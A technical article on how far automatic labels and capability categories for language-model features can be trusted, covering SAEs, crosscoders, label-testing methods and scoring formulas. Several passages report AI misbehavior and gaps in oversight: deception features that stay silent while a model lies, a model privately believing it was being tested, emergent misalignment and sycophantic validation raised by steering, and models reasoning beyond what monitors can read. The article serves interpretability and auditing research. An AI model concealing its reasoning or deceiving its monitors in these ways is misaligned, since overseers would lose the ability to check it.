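# How far automatic labels and capability categories for language model features can be trusted

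## From activations to a claim about capabilities

Automatic feature labeling uses ordinary words to describe what happens inside a language model. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations that neural networks learn. Researchers split the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, into many small units called features, and have another language model write a short description of each one. Some researchers then sort the descriptions into categories, such as safety or instruction following, count the features in each, and draw a conclusion about the model, such as that a training method strengthened its safety mechanisms. Getting from activations to a claim about capabilities takes several inferences, and an error in an early one can carry through to the final claim.

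### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model's state at a token is a list of numbers called the activation vector. An activation is one of these numbers, the value that a given unit takes on a given piece of text. The most obvious units to study are neurons. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines them as the intermediate dimensions of a layer's feed-forward network, the part that processes each token position separately.

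A neuron in a language model rarely stands for just one concept, which makes it hard to interpret a model neuron by neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a single neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and usually attribute them to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Each neuron therefore serves several concepts. This works because most concepts are absent from most text.

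A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It holds a dictionary of feature directions, usually many more than there are neurons, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, an encoder first computes how active each feature $i$ is on the activation vector $x$:

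$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(w_i \cdot x + b_i\right)$$

Here $w_i$ holds the feature's encoder weights, $b_i$ is a constant, and ReLU turns negative results into zero, so a feature is either off or positive. A decoder then rebuilds the vector from the feature directions $d_i$ and a constant vector $b$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following quantity small on average:

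$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|_2$$

The left-hand term measures how far the reconstructed vector is from the original. The other term penalizes feature activity, with a weight set by $\lambda$, and so pushes most features to zero on any one token. Neither term measures meaning, so researchers have to check afterwards whether the resulting features match concepts that a person would recognize.

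In a toy example, a layer has two neurons and a dictionary of three features: Arabic script with direction (1, 0), DNA sequences with (0, 1), and legal citations with (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder weights equal the directions, and all constants are zero. If a passage produces the activation vector (−3, −4), the encoder computes −3, −4 and 5 for the three features, ReLU changes these to 0, 0 and 5, and the decoder returns 5 × (−0.6, −0.8) = (−3, −4), the original vector. A single feature therefore accounts for the activity of both neurons. Both neurons are also polysemantic, since each takes part in the direction for legal citations and in one other. If another passage contains Arabic script at strength 2 and a legal citation at strength 5, the two add up to (−1, −4). The encoder then computes −1, −4 and 3.8, and ReLU sets the Arabic script feature to 0 even though the script is present. With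 more features than neurons, the decomposition is reliable only when few features are active together.

Real dictionaries are far larger and also reconstruct activations imperfectly. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the rebuilt vectors explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained. About 65 percent of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they stayed at zero throughout a sample of 10 million tokens.

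To compare two models, researchers train a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that covers both at once. The encoder takes both models' activations on the same text and computes one shared activation for each feature, while the decoder learns two directions for the feature, one per model. A direction that is long in a fine-tuned model and has almost no length in the base model suggests, but does not prove, that fine-tuning created the feature. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the standard penalty on activity can shrink the base model's direction to zero even when the concept is present there, or can leave a combination of other features to represent the base model's version of the concept. A different training rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active features in each batch of text, largely removed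 the problem in their experiments on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Labeling the results is still difficult because the comparison depends on features exclusive to one model, and *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) found that these tend to be more polysemantic and active on more text than other features, which makes them hard to interpret.

### From neurons to dictionaries of millions

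Automatic descriptions of neurons began in computer vision. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) brought them to language models in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. For each of the 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4 texts on which the neuron was active, had it write an explanation, and then had it predict the neuron's activations from that explanation. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, under the same title, that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Later that year, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined these explanations and found high error rates even among the most confident ones, and little to no evidence that the neurons played the causal role claimed for them.

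Sparse autoencoders offered better units to explain. Bricken and colleagues used them to learn dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. One team member rated neurons and features without knowing which was which, using a rubric where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12. When Anthropic's model Claude wrote explanations and predicted activations from them, it also did significantly better on features than on neurons. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in commercial use.

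The rater in the earlier study rated 162 features and neurons. Nobody is going to rate 34 million by hand, which is the main reason people automate the work. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) put the cost of explaining a million features with their open-source pipeline at only $200.

### One feature through the pipeline

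We can use the same pipeline to follow a single feature from raw activations to a label. Paulo and colleagues ran their dictionaries over 10 million tokens, mostly web text, and recorded where each feature was active. One feature was active in passages containing "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". Using such passages to describe the feature assumes that the corpus contains the situations in which the feature matters, and often it does not. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 30 percent were active fewer than 200 times in the sample and 15 percent were never active. On a corpus closer to the dictionary's training data, those shares fell to 15 percent and 1 percent.

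The explainer, in this case Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, then received 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked. Its explanation for this feature began "prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", with a note that they often indicate a return or reversal. The explanation is based on 40 short passages but is meant to cover everything the feature responds to, so its accuracy depends heavily on which passages the explainer gets. Many pipelines supply only the top-activating examples, the texts on which the feature takes its highest values. Paulo and colleagues found that these often yield specific explanations that miss the rest of the feature's range, while sampling evenly across the range can yield explanations too broad to be informative. What activates a feature strongly can differ greatly from what activates it weakly. In the one-layer model of Bricken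 and colleagues, 98 percent of the tokens on which one feature was strongly active were in Arabic script, compared with 25 percent of those on which it was barely active.

A scorer, which is either a different language model or another copy of the same one, then receives the explanation and a mixture of passages and predicts which passages activate the feature. Accurate predictions are evidence that the explanation fits text like the test passages, but weaker evidence about anything else. OpenAI warned that even high-scoring explanations of neurons might fail badly on unfamiliar text, since they were "simply describing a correlation".

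Once a feature has a label, a labeler assigns it to a category. The example label, words for going back, could fall under language, reasoning about change or general information processing, depending on the taxonomy. A more serious error is possible with categories such as safety or deception, because the category name turns a statement about texts into a statement about what the model does. A feature may be active on stories about liars and have no part in any lie the model tells. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception and power-seeking, and warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

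Counting features per category gives every feature equal weight, but the count can change with the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits) in their dictionary of 512 features, three in the dictionary of 4,096, and many more in a still larger one. All of these dictionaries described the same model, so the count of base64 features tripled between the first two without any change in what the model could do.

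The last step is to draw a conclusion about capabilities from the categorized features. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of Gemma 2 using 92 features unique to one and 113 unique to the other. They reported, among other things, that a training method had enhanced safety mechanisms by 32.8 percent. This claim treats a category's share of the features as a measure of a capability, but the share can change even when the number of features in the category does not. If 10 of 100 features fall under safety in one model and 10 of 80 in another, the share rises from 10 to 12.5 percent, a relative gain of 25 percent, though both models have 10 safety features. Boughorbel and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot definitively establish that the differences they found caused any particular difference in performance.

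### Reliability and validity

People can doubt this chain's reliability or its validity, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one doubt for an answer to both. Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when conditions that should not matter change. Validity is how well it captures what people say it captures. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is reliable, but not valid as a measure of weight.

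Explainers can agree on a wrong label when they all see the same passages. Suppose three explainers receive the same twenty top-activating passages for a feature, all about nerve gas, and all three write "chemical weapons". If the feature also activates more weakly on pesticides, floor cleaner and pharmacy leaflets, all three labels are wrong, and a fourth explainer given the same passages would very likely make the same mistake.

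Reliability still matters because a lack of it limits validity. If a taxonomy allows each feature only one category, and one run puts a feature under safety while another, with nothing relevant changed, puts it under formatting, at least one run is wrong. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), a study of how stable explanation scores are, covers only reliability and calls it a precondition for any claim of validity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also lists stability (whether a finding survives a new random seed or a paraphrase) separately from causal validity (whether the components identified are necessary, sufficient and specific for a behavior). *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), which concerns tests of AI behavior, illustrates validity with the example that a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users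 what they want to hear, should not merely measure politeness.

Whether a label is valid also depends on what is being claimed about the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that a feature may predict the sentiment of a text, let researchers steer the sentiment of the output, or mediate the model's own decision about sentiment, and that each claim needs its own test. A label such as "positive sentiment" fits all three claims, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

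The distinction matters because people want to use labels to audit models. OpenAI presented its work on neurons as a step towards detecting alignment and safety problems before and after deployment. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) offers its comparisons as part of an auditing toolkit, though only as a first step that rigorous validation must follow. A feature labeled "deception" may become active on a spy novel, which wastes some of an auditor's time. It may also stay at zero while the model deceives someone, which is a more serious error. Bricken and colleagues saw a harmless version of this second error when their Arabic feature was inactive on five instances of the Arabic prefix for "the", and a different Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. They could find the gap because Arabic has its own characters, so a simple program can tell where the script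 occurs, but no such program exists for deception.

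## What a label says about a feature

The label "deception" on a feature can stand for three claims. The topic claim is that the feature is active on text about deception, such as a report of a fraud trial. The behavior claim is that the feature is active when the model itself deceives someone. The causal claim is that the feature makes the model deceive, so raising its value leads to more lies, or setting it to zero leads to fewer. Each claim can be true while the other two are false, and most automatic labels come with evidence for only the topic claim.

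### Testing the three claims

We can test the claim that a feature responds to the topic of deception by comparing its activations on text about deception with its activations on other text. But a topic and its vocabulary usually occur together, so a feature that responds only to the word "fraud" will pass if every test passage about deception contains the word. To detect such a feature, the test also needs a passage about deception that doesn't use the word, such as a story about a man who sells a bridge he doesn't own, and a passage that uses the word but isn't about deception, such as a review that calls a dull film a fraud.

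Testing the behavior claim requires text that the model wrote, some way of knowing which answers were lies, and a comparison of lies with honest answers on the same topic. Suppose a feature is active in every conversation about financial fraud and in no others. An auditor collects 100 of the model's answers, 50 about fraud and 50 about gardening. The model lies in 40 of the fraud answers and 10 of the gardening answers. The feature is then active for 40 of the 50 lies and only 10 of the 50 honest answers, so it looks like a decent lie detector. But it is active for every fraud answer and no gardening answer, whether or not the answer is honest, so once the auditor knows the topic, the feature doesn't help identify the lies.

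For the causal claim, researchers have to intervene. They set the feature's value by hand, which they call steering, and check whether

$$P(\text{lie} \mid \mathrm{do}(f=\text{high})) > P(\text{lie} \mid \mathrm{do}(f=0))$$

where "do" marks a value that they imposed. If the imaginary model still lies about 50 times in 100 whatever value they choose, the feature has no effect on lying. A "refusal" feature could fail in a less obvious way. It might be active every time the model refuses a request, and so satisfy the behavior claim, but only register a decision that other parts of the model have already made. Setting it to zero would then leave the refusals as they were.

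Steering can also produce false positives. With the fraud feature turned up, the model might mention fraud in every answer while still telling the truth, and a judge who only checks whether the output matches the label "fraud" would count that as a success. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod notes in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) that a noticeable result usually requires a value higher than the feature would normally reach. Such a result is better evidence of what the feature can do to the model than of what it ordinarily does.

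### Labels from the text that activates a feature

A label based on top-activating examples can support only a claim about which topics activate the feature. The examples usually come from web text written by people rather than the model, so they don't show whether the feature is active when the model lies or refuses. The explainer, which writes the label, also doesn't receive any output that the feature influenced. Many labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, are made this way.

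Agents can make topic labels more accurate by testing them. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 reads ten of the passages that most activate a feature and proposes four explanations for it. For each explanation, GPT-5 writes new text that should activate the feature and is given the resulting activation. It then accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or tries a different test, and finally combines the surviving explanations. Keeping several explanations also allows for features that respond to more than one thing.

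Neuronpedia labeled one feature of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B as English negative contractions using "n't". When SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", the feature's activation stayed at zero, so SAGE narrowed the label to "can't". Passages containing "can't" fit both labels, so telling them apart requires a passage with another "n't" contraction. In a similar case, a feature for locks in program code did not respond to a sentence about a man turning the lock on a door.

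Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method at four layers of each of three models. Generative accuracy, which measures whether text written from an explanation activates the feature, was higher with SAGE at every layer, in the most extreme case 0.67 compared with 0.12. Predictive accuracy, which measures how well the explanation predicts activations on other text, improved less (from 0.52 to 0.68 in the same case) and did not improve at one layer. SAGE works by writing text that activates the feature, so its larger gain in generative accuracy is not surprising. The sample was also small, with ten features per layer. Han and colleagues say generative accuracy measures "causal validity", but it measures whether the text causes the feature to activate. The causal claim is about the effects of that activation, which SAGE does not test.

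It is also possible to do without an explainer and use labels that people have already written. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features of Gemma 2 to the tags on posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a feature was active, and if the share was above a threshold, they took the feature to predict a given tag, such as "baseball". They then scored each pairing of a feature with a tag using a version of the F1 score:

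$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

TP is the number of posts where the feature correctly predicts the tag, FP the number where it predicts the tag wrongly, and FN the number of tagged posts it misses. The weight on FP is $w$. The ordinary F1 score sets $w = 1$, which makes scores for common and rare tags hard to compare. Jørgensen and Hansen correct for this using the tag's share of all posts, $\pi$, and a fixed reference share, $\pi_0$, which they set to 0.001. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", and the feature picks out 80 of them along with 40 other posts. The ordinary score is 160/220, or 0.73. With the correction, $w$ is about 10 and the score drops to 0.27, so a feature has to be very specific to score well.

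A high score supports the topic claim, at least on these forums. Jørgensen and Hansen also steered the model with the matched features, after dropping those with a low "output score", a proxy for how well a feature can steer. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering, the features did almost as well as a baseline that used a light form of fine-tuning, but worse than simply asking the model to include the topic. Features chosen with only the interpretability-based parts of the method were also surprisingly good at producing their topics. A steered model that writes about baseball does what the label "baseball" would lead us to expect. For "deception", the same method could find a feature that makes the model write about deception, but we would still have to test whether the model lies when steered with it.

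### Labels from a feature's effect on the output

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, labeled features by what they do to the model's output. Their cheaper method, VocabProj, uses the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns the model's final state into a score, or logit, for each token that could come next. Applying it to the feature's decoder direction $d_i$ gives

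$$W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d_i)$$

where LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies before this step. The result is a list of the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses, and an explainer turns the list into a description. The other method, TokenChange, sets the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' logits change most. TokenChange involves an actual intervention, while VocabProj only predicts the effect from the weights.

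One feature was active mainly on sentences about business and competition, but turning it up made the model more likely to produce words for war. Gur-Arieh and colleagues interpret it as promoting the concept of war in social and business settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". A label based only on the text that activates the feature, or only on its effect on the output, would miss this.

They tested whether each label described what activates the feature and how the feature affects the model's output. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and five that should not, and the label passed if average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, they steered the model on open-ended prompts such as "I think", once with the labelled feature and once with each of two random features. A judge then had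 to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Labels from top-activating examples did better on the input test and output-based labels did better on the output test, often by large margins. Combining the three methods generally gave the best results on both tests.

Two labels for the same feature can pass both tests and still disagree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels by hand for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The top-activating and VocabProj labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different aspects that fit together, and for another 23, the VocabProj label was a more general version of the top-activating one. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. In one of these pairs, the label from activating text was about notable locations, organizations and events, while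 the label from the output was about self-reflection and purpose. The category someone chose for that feature would probably depend on which label they had.

Output-based labels can help find text that activates a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 apparently dead features of Gemma 2 2B and built prompts from the tokens and descriptions that their methods produced. The prompts activated 62 percent of the features from the residual stream (the running state that each layer adds to) and 9 percent of those from the feed-forward layers. For 73 percent of the revived features, a prompt containing only a start-of-text marker and one other token was enough.

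Output-based labels support only a limited form of the causal claim, because a judge who matches a label to text generated from "I think" prompts mostly learns what the model talks about. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is fairly noisy and that their methods work poorly on features that are hard to put into words, such as those that track position. They also did not separate the concepts a feature promotes from those it suppresses. This leaves a label like "refusal" seriously ambiguous, because the feature could make refusals either more or less likely.

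Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, also worked from the weights but looked at both the input and output sides of a feature. They compared the encoder weights with the model's embedding of each token to find which tokens are likely to activate the feature, and used the same calculation as VocabProj to find which tokens it promotes. They counted a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and in the model's embeddings, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens.

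By this standard, about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B were semantic on the output side. The share depends on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set at the median values for a layer two-thirds of the way through each model. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the early layers passed on the output side, but more than half did at the final layer. On the input side, the pass rate was very high in the early layers and negligible after the first third of the model. An output-based label for an early feature of this model may therefore miss the feature's meaning, which is more likely to be found on the input side.

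To check how semantic features affect the model's output, Liu and Deng set them to zero on the text that activated them most, and did the same with matched features that had no coherent set of tokens. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the model and layer, removing the semantic feature had the larger effect on the logit of its top token. The median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. This is direct causal evidence, but only about individual tokens. A feature that promotes "lie", "lied" and "lying" would pass this test even if it didn't make the model any less honest. A feature that fails may still do something useful, such as influence which earlier words the next layer attends to, which a list of tokens would not reveal.

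### Models that put activations into words

Researchers have also trained language models to describe features directly. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, gave Google's Gemma 3 a fixed prompt asking for an explanation and added a feature's decoder direction to the model's state $h$ at one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{d_i}{\|d_i\|}$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the state vectors at that point and $\alpha$ controls the strength. They then trained the later layers to produce the feature's Neuronpedia label. The resulting model, called a verbalizer, needs no example texts to label a new feature.

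The best version of the verbalizer agreed with Neuronpedia on 52.3 percent of unseen features that met the quality standard for the training data, and on 56.1 percent of those that met a stricter standard. Agreement reached 80.5 percent on 200 features from the beginning of the dictionary, which the dictionary's training method prioritizes. Before the verbalizer training, the same model agreed on at most 2.5 percent of each set, so it has clearly learned to extract information about a label from a direction. It also worked on a second dictionary for the same layer, even though it had not been trained on that dictionary.

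A description of a feature's decoder direction doesn't necessarily support the causal claim, even though that direction is what the feature adds to the model's state. The verbalizer learned from labels that came from top-activating text, and Meng and colleagues graded it against labels of the same kind. Even perfect agreement would only mean that it had reproduced those labels, errors included. A disagreement isn't always a mistake, either. For one feature that always peaked on the word "forever", Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the verbalizer's was "forever". Meng and colleagues say that the verbalizer's descriptions need independent validation.

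Other tools describe a whole activation vector instead of individual features. *LatentQA* trains a model to answer open-ended questions about activations, using a dataset whose labels are themselves automatic approximations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses no labels and trains one copy of a model to turn an activation vector into text and another to rebuild the vector from that text. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so the company counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

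An explanation of this kind describes the model's state at a particular moment, so it can be evidence about the behavior claim in a way that a label from web text can't. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they corroborated the findings with independent methods. They needed to do this because the training doesn't explicitly reward explanations for being faithful or even readable. The two copies could in principle settle on wording that lets the vector be rebuilt well but misleads a human reader. Lenses, which read out concepts from a model's intermediate layers, need similar care. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved one partly by filtering spurious tokens from its output.

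Interest in such tools is growing because models are getting harder to monitor by reading what they write. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to decompose models fully toward safety work that could be useful now or within 18 months. One reason he gives is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Investigations of misbehavior also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which a topic label does little to reveal.

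### Labels with causal tests behind them

OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment shows how much a feature's label can change once researchers run causal tests. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on bad advice about one narrow subject makes it malicious on unrelated ones. In earlier work, OpenAI looked for features that became more active after such training. Several related to misaligned personas, and steering with them could push models toward or away from misalignment.

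OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines the 1,000 features whose activity fell most, out of 2 million in a dictionary for GPT-4o. The feature with the largest drop was most active on web documents that GPT-5 summarized as "instructional explanatory content". On its own, this label supports only the topic claim, and few people would categorize it as safety-related. In conversations, however, the feature was most active on the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply, and it was more active when the model answered as the assistant than as a user. This is evidence for the behavior claim. Turning the feature up in the misaligned models brought their misalignment scores below 1 percent while their answers stayed coherent. OpenAI named it the "assistant persona" feature, and there is evidence for all three claims under that name.

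Many of the features that best restored good behavior caused only limited misalignment when OpenAI turned them down in the original model. So a feature can be enough to restore a behavior without being necessary for it. The ten most effective features also included one for sad news and another for quotations in official announcements. A reader could not predict from either label that the feature would restore good behavior. However, steering with these features made the models less coherent, so part of the improvement may be a side effect of the intervention.

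Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, changed how OpenAI chooses which features to steer. They collected pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts and estimated how much each feature had contributed to the bad ones. For a feature with direction $d_i$, the estimate at one token is

$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a-\bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

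where $a$ is the model's activation vector, $\bar{a}$ is its average over many prompts, and $g$ is the gradient, which measures how a small change in $a$ would affect the model's loss on the answer (a lower loss means a more likely answer). The estimate is large and positive only if the feature is more active than usual and its activity makes the answer more likely. Steering then showed that this method found more features with a causal effect than picking those whose activation differed most between a misaligned model and an aligned one. A big change in a feature's activity after training is therefore a poor guide to whether it causes the new behavior.

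The same feature ranked first in two cases, one on emergent misalignment and one on a model that validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. Steering with it produced a 53 percent increase in misalignment and a 40 percent increase in undesirable validation. GPT-5 described the feature as long-form political argumentation when given its top-activating texts, but as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary" when given the steered output. Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it the "provocative" feature. An auditor relying on the first description would have had little reason to investigate it.

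### Whether meaning has parts

All these methods assume that a feature can have a meaning of its own. Grindrod considers a stronger idea, that features are the basic parts of word meanings. On this view, the meaning of "king" in a language model might combine features for masculine, royal and leader. The rival view, holism, is that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. Language models seem to fit holism well, since they place words with similar meanings close together.

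Grindrod argues that features need not be parts of the meaning just because a sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations by adding them together. By analogy, if we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be interchangeable. We could rebuild many words from a shared stock of columns, but we would learn nothing from the columns about what the words mean. Grindrod accepts that many features, unlike the columns, correspond to something a person can recognize.

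The actual features Grindrod examines, though, don't look much like basic meanings. For the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, four features from the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues made a noticeable contribution. One was for forms of "grow" and carried most of the meaning. The others were for the ending "-ing", the first person, and verbs to do with the body. Larger dictionaries may move further from basic meanings. A small dictionary might have features for red, blue, green, circle and square, while a larger one has a feature for each combination, such as blue square, so that only one feature has to be active at a time. For the same reason, a feature for women's names can become one for women's names other than Lily if Lily has its own feature.

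The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised an older objection. If the meaning of "red" consists of color plus something else, we should be able to take color away and have a meaning left over, but it is hard to see what that would be. Features also come in degrees, and it isn't clear what it would mean for a king to have half the usual amount of royalty.

Defenders of decomposition can use the point about degrees to support their view. Perhaps earlier attempts to define words failed because they treated each part as simply present or absent. They can also say that whether meanings have parts is an empirical question, and that features learned from huge amounts of real language are a new kind of evidence. The verbalizer offers them some support. When Meng and colleagues added the directions for "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts", it produced "love of coffee", although this was a selected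 example from a model trained to write sensible labels. Better dictionaries might also help. Matryoshka sparse autoencoders learn nested groups of features, and their training pushes some of these features to be more general, which reduces the problems with Lily and the blue square. Grindrod, who remains unconvinced, looked at a sample from the most general group and found a feature as specific as error handling in a particular kind of code compilation.

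A label can be accurate however this dispute is resolved, because none of the three claims requires a feature to be a basic unit of meaning. "Blue square" can accurately describe what activates a feature even if blue and square are more basic.

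## How explanations are scored

An explanation's score measures how well a scorer can predict what the feature does from the explanation alone. Most methods use a formula to compare the scorer's predicted activations on a set of texts with the real ones. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) fits 19 existing methods into this scheme. The methods differ in their formula, their scorer, whether a prediction covers one token or a whole text, and their test texts. The choice of texts matters a great deal. These scores are evidence only about the topic claim.

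### Six ways to score an explanation

Bills and colleagues scored their explanations of GPT-2's neurons by simulation. The scorer reads the explanation and predicts an activation $s_t$ for every token $t$ of a text. The score is the Pearson correlation between these predictions and the real activations $a_t$:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

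A perfect score is 1, and predictions unrelated to the activations score 0 on average. The scale of the predictions doesn't affect the score, so a scorer that predicts half the true value at every token still gets 1. Researchers usually run simulation on a mixture of top-activating and random texts, because a feature stays at zero on most random text and a purely random sample would have to be very large to include enough activations. The mixture gives strong activations far more weight than they have in ordinary text.

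Paulo and colleagues argue that an explanation should work as a classifier, separating texts on which the feature is active from texts on which it isn't. A feature's activation is zero almost everywhere, so most of the variation comes from whether the feature is active rather than how strongly it activates. In their simplest test, detection, the scorer receives the explanation and five texts at a time, and answers 1 for each text on which it expects the feature to be active and 0 for the others. For most comparisons, they used 100 activating texts per feature, spread evenly from its weakest activations to its strongest, and 100 texts on which it was inactive.

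If TP, FP and FN again count correct identifications, false alarms and misses, and TN counts the inactive texts that the scorer correctly rejects, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+FP+FN+TN}$$

The detection score is the accuracy, and guessing gives 0.5 when the sample contains equal numbers of active and inactive texts.

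Take an invented feature that responds to fermentation. Its top-activating examples all happened to be about bread, so the explainer labeled it "baking". A scorer with this label might give the following answers on ten short texts:

| Text | Feature active | Scorer's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the dough to rise overnight | yes | yes |
| Knead the yeast into the flour | yes | yes |
| Her sourdough starter died in August | yes | yes |
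| He brews beer in the garage | yes | no |
| Bury the kimchi jar for a month | yes | no |
| She iced the cake for his birthday | no | yes |
| The train to Leeds leaves at nine | no | no |
| Interest rates fell in March | no | no |
| My cousin plays the oboe | no | no |
| The judge adjourned the hearing | no | no |

Of the four texts the scorer called active, three were, so precision is 0.75. It found three of the five active texts, so recall is 0.6. Seven of its ten answers were right, so the detection score is 0.7. The beer and kimchi texts show that the label is too narrow, and the cake text shows that it also covers things the feature doesn't respond to.

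The precision would be much lower on ordinary text. According to Paulo and colleagues, most features are active in less than 0.1 percent of their dataset. Suppose the fermentation feature is active on 1 text in 1,000 and the scorer keeps the same error rates. Among 100,000 texts, the scorer would pick out 60 of the 100 where the feature is active and about 20,000 of the rest, so precision would be around 0.3 percent. A balanced sample is useful for comparing labels, but a score of 0.7 doesn't mean someone could use the label to find the feature's activity in a large corpus.

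Fuzzing applies the same idea to tokens. The scorer receives texts with some tokens marked and judges whether every marked token fits the explanation. In some texts the marked tokens are the ones that activated the feature, and in others they are the wrong ones. In the second text of the table, a correct version might mark "yeast" and an incorrect one "the". The score is again accuracy, and chance level is 0.5 for a balanced sample.

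The way a pipeline places the marks can reveal which markings are correct. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia, covering 500 features of GPT-2. A rule that ignored the explanation had a balanced accuracy of 0.969 (the average of its accuracy on correct and on incorrect markings), while the language models given the explanation scored 0.838. The level of a fuzzing score is therefore weak evidence about the explanation, though the study did not show that fuzzing ranks features wrongly.

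Embedding and surprisal scores rank texts instead of sorting them into two groups. For the embedding score, a small model turns the explanation and each text into vectors, and texts whose vectors point in a similar direction to the explanation's rank higher. For the surprisal score, a language model computes how much more probable a text $x$ becomes when the explanation $z$ precedes it in place of a stock phrase $\tilde z$, "Various unrelated sentences":

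$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde z)$$

The final score in both methods is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen active text ranks above a randomly chosen inactive one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives 0.5.

Intervention scoring is the only one of the six that involves the causal claim. Paulo and colleagues let the model continue a prompt $x$ twice, once normally, producing text $g$, and once with the feature steered, producing text $i$. They then measured how much more probable the explanation $z$ became to a scorer that had read the steered text:

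$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\log p(z \mid i) - \mathbb{E}_{g}\log p(z \mid g)\,\big]$$

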